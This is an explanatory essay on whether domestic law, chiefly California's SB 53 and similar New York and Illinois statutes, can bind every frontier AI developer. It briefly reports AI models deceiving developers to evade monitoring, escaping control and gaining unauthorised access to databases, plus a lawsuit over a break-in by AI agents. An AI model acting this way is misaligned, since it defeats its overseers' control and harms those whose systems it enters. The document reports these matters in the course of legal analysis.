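# Can one country's law bind every frontier AI developer? Domestic regulation, relocation and the China argument

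## The claim, and what it means for a law to reach a company

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Several US statutes define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train these models. Most are American, and several are headquartered in or near San Francisco.

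Governments have been writing rules for frontier AI developers since about 2023. Because so many of these developers work in one country, some people conclude that a single legislature, such as the US Congress or perhaps even California's, could bind them all without waiting for a treaty. Others answer that the companies would leave, or that developers in China would carry on regardless. Both sides tend to conflate three questions: whom a law covers on paper, whom a government can compel in practice, and whether the work would move elsewhere.

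### The argument in five steps

No single published work sets out the whole argument. Assembled from parts, it runs like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce, specialised chips.
2. Export controls keep those chips from rival countries, above all China.
3. So frontier developers are few, and American.
4. A host state (the country or US state where a developer has its headquarters, staff, assets or computers) can compel companies on its soil.
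5. So one legislature can bind every frontier developer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to making the whole argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He wants democracies to slow autocracies down by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could then use the extra time to build AI more carefully, while their own companies kept competing "under the umbrella of a common legal framework". His version differs from the full argument in two important ways. He writes of democracies rather than a single country making the law, and he says in a footnote that he does not think the delay can last more than a few years, because by then the rivals will build their own chips. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he goes further on domestic law and calls for mandatory testing, with a government power to block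 the release of models that fail. Abroad, though, he still relies on a coalition of states that each keep authority over their own affairs.

The bluntest version is *America First*, an unsigned newsletter piece from the summer of 2026. It asserts that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the US could therefore slow AI progress alone. Its argument relies on distillation rather than chips. It supposes that Chinese developers advance largely by training their models on the outputs of American ones, so slower American releases would slow Chinese ones too. The piece calls this speculation. If it were right, a US law could hold back Chinese developers without binding them, which is a different and in some ways more modest claim than step 5.

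The fullest defence of the first step is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. He starts from the growth in training runs. GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 operations and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times more. He thought another increase of that size, to 2×10^29, was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, about what a city of a million people uses. Only the largest technology companies and their partners could pay for that. The supply chain is also concentrated. At many of its steps only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concludes that governance can concentrate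 on five to ten companies worldwide. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the premise directly: "There is no frontier AI without frontier compute."

Belfield acknowledges that a failure of the scaling trend, a large gain in algorithmic efficiency, or a practical way to spread training over many small sites would undermine this. There is already some evidence against the premise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which gained its abilities from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use rather than from a much bigger training run. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Longer reasoning also requires chips, so the premise still holds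 in a looser form, but the link between one giant training run and one dangerous model, which makes the frontier so easy to find, has weakened.

Step 3 claims both that there are few frontier developers and that they are American, and these claims need separate support. Expensive chips explain why there are few, but the claim that they will be American depends on the export controls working. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, place the producers of the most capable models in the US and China, which together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. In a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic treats a commanding lead for democracies as not yet secured. It warns that China could be competitive near the frontier if policymakers loosen the controls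 or fail to build on the present lead.

The best sources for step 4 concern federal power. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies two promising tools for overseeing frontier models: the export regulations and the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It adds that a robust regime of tracking and licensing would probably need new legislation. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could already stop a frontier developer from moving its chips and money abroad.

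Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation for the Hoover Institution, rejects this conclusion. He accepts that a country can govern how people use AI inside its borders, but denies that any one jurisdiction can constrain which capabilities come to exist, because researchers publish their knowledge, anyone can buy computing power, and hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries do the work. If Belfield's figures are roughly right, fewer of those institutions can afford a frontier training run than Koonin suggests. Still, he is right that binding today's leading developers is different from limiting what anyone can build. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, had earlier named two questions as particularly important, how far the US could extend its rules abroad and whether a developer could "effectively move" out of their way, and asked readers who knew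 the answers to contact him.

One can also want American regulation without believing step 5. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that the US may regulate alone because much of the harm is domestic, just as it passed the Clean Air Act without waiting for China to pass an equivalent. His argument is about whether a country should regulate, which leaves open whom the regulation would reach.

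### What chip export controls restrict

US export controls are federal rules, mainly the Export Administration Regulations, that require permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department administers them. They can apply outside the US, so a chip from a foreign factory may need a US licence if its maker used certain American tools or designs. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export.

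The AI export controls began with the machines that make chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the current phase to 2018, when Washington started pressing the Netherlands to keep the most advanced lithography tools from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. One Dutch company, ASML, makes these tools, which cost more than $100 million each. In October 2022 the US explicitly targeted AI by restricting both chipmaking equipment and AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands followed with similar limits on equipment, and Washington has tightened its own rules several times since.

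Remote access to computing power is harder to control, because a Chinese company can rent American chips in a data centre abroad without any chip entering China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a mid-2026 survey of export controls, reports that the controls have spread to cloud services. It also lists a bill to close gaps in the cloud controls, the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed only the House by then. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models for the first time, against Anthropic.

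The restrictions on equipment hurt Chinese chipmaking badly, according to AI Frontiers. The US commerce secretary testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China had legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Smuggling made up part of the shortfall, and a shell company working with Huawei procured more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. Yet Chinese models stayed close to American ones on standard tests. The shortage seemed to affect deployment more than model quality. DeepSeek had to limit access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it could not serve everyone who wanted it.

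American Action Forum credits US firms with 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This is weaker evidence for step 3 than it looks, because the breakdown (Nvidia 67 per cent, Google 18, Amazon 11) suggests that the figure sorts capacity by who designed the chips. Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies, so the figure does not show who owns the computers or where they are. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is a better guide. It estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that one leading American developer has about three and a half times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That is a big advantage, but a gap of three and a half to one between individual companies does not stop the smaller one from competing.

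So step 2 needs weaker wording. American Action Forum expects the controls to slow China rather than stop it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of restriction at once. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), writing in Lawfare, think that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the US can still regulate at home without stifling competition. In the weaker version of step 2, "few and American" holds only for a period, which is also how Amodei's footnote treats it.

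The controls also impose no safety duties on anyone in China. They limit which chips a Chinese developer can buy, but not what it can train on the chips it has. Belfield has proposed linking chip access to safety through a treaty, not yet adopted, under which only countries with certified oversight of frontier training could import advanced chips.

### Coverage on paper, enforcement in practice

Legal coverage is the set of people and acts to which a law applies on paper. Enforcement reach is the set of people whom a government can in practice investigate, fine, stop by court order or arrest. Coverage is easy to extend. Congress could pass a statute that covers every company on earth that trains a model above 10^26 operations. Step 5 would then be true on paper, but federal marshals could not enter an office in Hangzhou to enforce the statute.

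International law makes much the same distinction. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to legislate about events abroad but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission.

Governments usually base a law's reach on territory, nationality, or effects and sales in their market. Territory is the simplest basis. If a French company trained a model in Texas, American law could govern the training run because it happened there. Nationality lets a government regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Belfield uses both when he asks how a government can ensure the safety of systems "trained within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory". In the regime he sketches, US companies would have to report large foreign computing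 jobs in the data centres they own. This duty would apply to them because they are American.

A country can apply its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, and this is the most flexible ground for reaching a foreign company. American courts developed it in antitrust law. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, a federal appeals court held that US law could reach agreements that foreign companies made abroad, if those companies meant to affect American imports and succeeded. Selling a product in a country is the simplest way to have effects there.

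A ground of jurisdiction entitles a government to make a rule. To make a company obey it, the government also needs leverage, such as an executive it can subpoena, a bank account or data center it can seize, or future sales the company doesn't want to lose. Courts in other countries rarely collect its fines.

### Host states and market states

A host state has nearly all of these levers before there is any product to sell, and it still has them if the model never leaves the company. In Belfield's sequence for domestic regulation, the developer notifies the government before a training run and submits a risk assessment, auditors check data centres while they operate, and the finished model must pass tests before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for starting early because dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training. They would regulate the company rather than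 the model, so that a regulator could also examine how it protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety-critical systems.

A market state, where people buy or use a developer's models wherever they were made, has fewer means of control over the developer. The leading example of a market state's law is the European Union's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It can also apply to a provider outside the Union when people inside use its system's output. In an example from *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a European lender relies on a credit score produced by a system in Lagos or Nairobi, and the Act may apply even though the system never left Africa. The Act's drafters wanted to prevent regulatory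 arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while continuing the same business. Recital 22, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), gives the purpose as preventing circumvention of the regulation.

The Act may also reach models that a developer keeps to itself. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds nothing in the Act's treatment of "output", or in its definition of an AI system, that clearly excludes internal systems. On that reading, the Act would cover an American developer that ran an unreleased system at home and shared its output within the EU. The reading is generous, and the recital, which refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", may be narrower than the article, which requires only that the output be used there. Even on the generous reading, something has to reach the EU, so this rule does not apply to a developer that trains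 a model in Indiana, uses it only in San Francisco and sends nothing to Europe.

A country where a developer sells its models can also regulate how they were made. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, so a developer that wants to sell in Europe brings part of its training under European rules. But those rules bind the developer only while it wants to sell there. It can delay or skip a European release, though that would not free it from the laws of the country where it is headquartered.

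### Where the developers are

The table lists eight leading developers as of late 2026. Its last column is the least certain. Redwood Research looked for estimates of where each frontier company's computing power is and found no good ones, although it believes that the main suppliers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, keep almost all their AI data centres in the US. The table shows large sites that the companies or their suppliers have made public, and a given model may have come from a different site.

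| Developer | Headquarters | Parent or controlling body | Main known training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Abilene, Texas; Microsoft data centres |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | None | Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana; Google data centres |
| Google DeepMind | London | Alphabet, Mountain View, California | Google data centres, mostly in the US |
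| Meta | Menlo Park, California | None | New Albany, Ohio; Richland Parish, Louisiana |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Palo Alto, California | SpaceX, Texas | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Mistral | Paris | None | South of Paris; rented capacity |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | None | Not public |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou, China | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Not public |

Congress could reach the first five through a headquarters or parent company, and through the chips. Four of the five have their head offices in California, as does the fifth's parent company, but none of the named training sites is in the state. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large frontier developers disclose their safety practices, therefore depends on the state's power over companies and their staff rather than over machines. That may be enough for a disclosure law, but a rule requiring on-site inspections of the data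 centres would need help from Texas or Tennessee.

Britain and the US could each disrupt a training run at Google DeepMind, but neither controls the whole operation. British authorities can question its researchers and search its London offices. American authorities can give orders to Alphabet, which owns the company and most of the computers it uses. A US statute would reach DeepMind if it covered parent companies and their subsidiaries, rather than only developers headquartered in the US.

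Mistral is based in the EU and sells its products there. The US is only a market for Mistral and the source of its chip designs. Congress could set conditions on Mistral's American sales, but it could not send anyone to Paris to examine a model that Mistral had not released.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are the hardest cases for step 5. Their staff, headquarters and owners are in China, so the US is at most a market state for them. That gives it little leverage, because both publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. An American company can use such a model without buying anything from its developer.

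Whether these two companies refute the argument depends on what "frontier" means. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. If the frontier includes only the very best models, step 3 holds for now, but the conclusion is then only that the US can bind the current leaders, provided they are American. If it includes models near the best, or every model above a fixed number of operations, the claim is already doubtful. A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper, a point that Ball and Ramakrishnan recount critics making about SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that used the 10^26 threshold. Those additional developers need not be in California or even in the United States.

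## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's legislature is better placed than any other state's to bind frontier developers, because most of the leading American ones have their head offices there. In September 2025 the state enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first US statute written specifically for frontier developers. It took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely resemble it.

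SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers build in a way to shut a model down completely, a requirement that Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) lists among the controversial provisions the legislature dropped. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write down their safety practices, publish them and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims.

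### Who counts as a frontier developer

The statute defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. That partly addresses the problem that OpenAI's o1 raised. But the total excludes the computing a model uses to reason while answering a question, so a small model that reasons for a long time can still fall outside the law.

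The developer must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing itself. A company that downloads another developer's large model and lightly fine-tunes it is probably not a frontier developer. New York copied this wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it excludes firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models. An American cloud company could therefore offer a Chinese open-weight model without having any of these duties.

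Some models have already crossed SB 53's 10^26 threshold, though explanations of the law still circulate that claim none has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had each used several times that much computing. Most of the leading models released since then have probably crossed the threshold too. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used. California has the same problem, since it largely depends on developers to recognise that the law covers them.

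The fixed number in SB 53's definition will also become outdated. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets the definition, but only the legislature can change the number. An earlier draft would have allowed quicker changes by letting the attorney general make rules.

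### What the law requires, and what it costs to ignore

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

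The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they identify and address catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

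Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement explicitly covers models that never leave their developer, whereas it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act does. However, it relies on the company to carry out a substantive assessment.

The statute defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The definition otherwise covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Ziosi and others point out that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases.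 As the statute is worded, a developer would not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed well below $1 billion and the model had not deceived the developer.

SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and less than 0.01 per cent for OpenAI, which reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties under SB 53 but face no civil penalty under this provision. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

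The fines are too small to give a company of OpenAI's size much reason to obey, let alone to leave the state. A state attorney general publicly alleging that a company broke its own safety promises probably puts more pressure on it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was a rather different law when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the result closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version no longer covers distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

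New York's law is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's running costs. If a large developer is privately held, its statement must name its main owners. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

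Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its main addition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Under the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

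An audit requirement helps a state oversee companies beyond its borders. Illinois cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas, but it can order a company that does business in Illinois to hire an auditor and give that auditor access to the relevant records, wherever they are. The audit checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

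| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Stated link to the state | None in the definition of a developer | The model is developed, deployed or operating there | Only in the rule on disclosure statements |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
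| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of what it calls an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

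### The same laws applied to three companies

The row on links to the state matters most for step 5 of the argument. SB 53's definition of a developer has no geographic limit, so the person who trains the model could be in San Francisco, Austin or Paris. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, by contrast, covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Illinois uses similar words only for its disclosure statements. In the Illinois Senate's version, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor have no geographic limit either.

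These laws reach OpenAI easily. It is a large frontier developer with its headquarters and most of its senior staff in San Francisco, and it sells to people in all three states. California can demand documents and question witnesses without outside help. New York's clause applies model by model, so it makes a difference only for models that OpenAI does not release. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas and used it only in San Francisco, SB 53 would still require summaries of any risk assessments, but the RAISE Act would not apply. It might apply if even one engineer worked on the model from OpenAI's New York office.

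Suppose a developer has its headquarters in Austin, its computers near Abilene and no staff in California. SB 53's literal wording covers the developer even if it never sells anything to a Californian, but a court would probably read the statute more narrowly. California's Supreme Court presumes that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it clearly says so, as in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). A California court also cannot hear a case against a company unless the company has some connection to the state.

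If the Texan company sells subscriptions in California, that connection probably allows the attorney general to sue it there over the models it sells. A judgment against it would be easier to enforce than one against a foreign company, since the US Constitution generally makes each state honour the civil judgments of the others. There is an old exception for penalties. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect a statutory penalty from a Louisiana insurer. Later decisions have narrowed that case without clearly settling whether the exception covers a civil penalty like SB 53's, so the Texan company could still invoke it to resist collection in Texas. The exception would do little to protect any money the company held in a California bank, because California could collect that through its own courts.

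New York's law would cover the same company as soon as it offered its model to New Yorkers, but would not apply if the company kept the model in Texas.

It is unclear whether SB 53 covers Mistral, because the French company has not published how much computing it used for its largest models and outsiders cannot tell whether it has crossed the 10^26 threshold. Its 2025 revenue was reportedly below $500 million, which would keep it out of the large tier for 2026 either way. If it crossed only the computing threshold, it would have to produce transparency and incident reports but would face no civil penalty for failing to do so. If it also crossed the revenue threshold, California could sue over its American business and try to collect from its American customers or accounts, though probably not through French courts. Mistral could also stop selling in the US, which would be far easier for it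 than for OpenAI because its main market is in Europe.

SB 53 covers much more on paper than California could enforce by itself. That hardly matters for the leading American developers, because nearly all of them are in the state or sell there. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as companies did with Europe's privacy law. This is easy to believe for disclosure, because people in Texas can also read a safety framework published for Californians.

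### The constitutional limit on state laws

A state that regulates companies elsewhere risks a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it unduly, even when Congress has not legislated. Courts nearly always strike down laws that favour local businesses. SB 53 does not favour Californian developers, because it applies to them and to outside developers alike, and they bear most of its burden.

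The more serious objection is that a state is regulating what happens beyond its borders. Its greatest success against an internet law was in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). New York had made it a crime to use a computer to send minors sexually explicit material that was harmful to them. Librarians, publishers and others sued, and a federal judge in Manhattan blocked the law. She reasoned that people posting web pages could not keep New Yorkers from seeing them, so New York was in effect regulating people in every other state. She also found that the burden on trade outweighed the law's small benefit to children in New York, since prosecutors could do little about material from abroad. Finally, she held that the internet, like the railways, needed consistent national rules.

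That reasoning would weigh against SB 53, because a model trained in Texas and sold online to the whole country closely resembles a web page that anyone can open. But *Pataki* was the decision of a single trial judge, and the Supreme Court has since rejected the broadest version of her first reason.

The Supreme Court did so in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Nearly all of the state's pork comes from other states, so almost all the farmers who had to rebuild their barns were outside California. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. The justices unanimously rejected this rule. They reasoned that many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere, and that a company that wants to sell in a state must usually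 meet the state's conditions.

The court left some limits in place by distinguishing an older case about a law that directly regulated transactions outside a state by people with no connection to it. The text of SB 53 has no geographic limit, which could be a problem if California ever tried to enforce it against the Texan company that sells nothing in the state. New York's scope clause avoids this problem, and MultiState thinks it could help protect the RAISE Act against a Dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

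State laws can also be challenged under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Supreme Court held that a state law which treats everyone alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that buyers would know the fruit was from Arizona. The grower already had a packing plant just over the border in California, and obeying would have meant building another for about $200,000. The Court struck down the order under this test.

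The *Pike* test still applies after *Ross*, but its results are hard to predict. Five justices ruled against the pork producers. Some thought judges cannot weigh a moral interest in animal welfare against dollars, and some thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. The other four would have let the case continue.

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, think state AI bills like California's and New York's may fail such a test. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that the bills impose costs far outside the state that greatly exceed the local benefits. They would leave the national AI market to Congress and let states police harmful uses within their borders. Their argument about costs is weak against SB 53 as enacted, because a developer writes one framework for the whole country,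 decides most of what goes into it and can reuse documents it already publishes. Even if the local benefit is small, it is hard to call that burden clearly excessive.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation that a state law that changed training itself would be different. A farmer can build different pens for Californian pork, he writes, but a developer cannot afford 50 training runs to satisfy 50 states, so any change one state requires will affect the model that everyone else uses. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025, Frazier also warned against the impression that confusing court rulings have relaxed the constitutional limits on states.

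He is right about the engineering, but his comparison understates how much the pork industry said the same thing. The producers in *Ross* lost even though they told the court that their supply chain mixed meat from many farms, so keeping Californian pork separate was impractical and the rule would govern farms nationwide. A developer challenging a limit on training would have a stronger version of their argument, because it cannot split one model into two after training. The state would also have a stronger reply, since courts have traditionally deferred more to safety rules than to rules about the origin of produce such as melons.

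### Can a company follow different rules in different states?

Websites can now estimate a visitor's location from their IP address, and streaming and gambling companies routinely vary what they offer from place to place. *Pataki* rested partly on the idea that a website could not tell where its visitors were, so supporters of state regulation can reply that an AI company could follow California's rules in California and Texas's in Texas.

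*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) supports this reply. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, and noted how much the internet had changed since its decisions of the 1990s and early 2000s. Pornhub had already responded to the law by blocking visitors in Texas. The argument is that if a state can impose such a duty on websites run from anywhere, a company cannot be exempt from state law just because it sells its product online to the entire country.

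The case supports the argument only indirectly. It was about free speech, and the justices did not decide what the Commerce Clause allows. Its facts also fit some AI laws much better than others. After training, a company can adjust a chatbot separately for each user, giving it different instructions for a teenager in Illinois, adding a label for users in New York or switching off a feature in Texas. But a rule on which data a developer may train with, or how much testing it must do before continuing a training run, applies before there are any users to locate.

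A developer can use geolocation to withhold a finished model from a state. This would take the developer outside a law like New York's, as long as nobody develops or operates the model there, but not outside the literal wording of SB 53. New York's law is therefore easier to avoid, even though it has the safer constitutional footing. However, abandoning customers in New York would cost any leading developer far more than filing a few reports. Blocking does not work for an open-weight model once people can copy it.

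### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The federal government has taken up the constitutional objections. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force. The task force is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal national rules, including on the ground that they unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

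An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override one by passing a law, but it had enacted no general AI law by the autumn of 2026. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, and Illinois acted the next month.

The main court case has been about Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which has little to do with frontier safety. The act required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing mainly that it compelled speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the Colorado legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. In late October Addicting Info's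 *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an overview of the dispute between Washington and the states, still described Colorado as the test case.

Even a clear win for xAI would have little bearing on SB 53. The company objected mainly on speech grounds and the Justice Department on equal protection grounds, and neither objection depended on whether a state may regulate a training run in another state. The case does show that a developer can get the Justice Department's support if it challenges a state law in court, and suing is cheaper than moving.

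As Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains, all three state laws let developers meet certain state duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. In California this applies to incident reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must first approve the federal standard. Illinois would let a federal standard satisfy the whole Act if that standard also required independent audits.

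### Enforcement so far

SB 53's first year has produced little public evidence of enforcement, partly because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report until January 2027, so a developer could have reported an incident in March without the public knowing. Ziosi and others, writing in November 2026, still treat basic matters as the state's to decide, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

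The best-known allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework therefore required extra safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

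The dispute was about a promise that OpenAI had written itself. SB 53 turned the promise into a legal duty, but it lets the company choose the wording and change it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that fears such complaints therefore has an incentive to promise less. New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk, and Illinois's auditors will have to say whether the developer did what it promised.

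California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating the complaint, and no penalty is known to have followed. The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents.

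## OpenAI and California: talk of leaving, then a lawsuit

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI or its executives talked three times about regulation driving companies away, once in Europe and twice in California. The company stayed each time. In October 2025 it promised California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it would keep its headquarters in the state, and just over a year later he sued the company.

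### The warnings about Europe and SB 1047

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was preparing its version of the AI Act, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might treat general systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, called such talk attempted blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin later that year, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

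Altman was talking about leaving the European market. OpenAI had no European headquarters to move, so carrying out the threat would have meant giving up its European customers. That would have freed it from most of the Act, but the loss of business would have been enormous.

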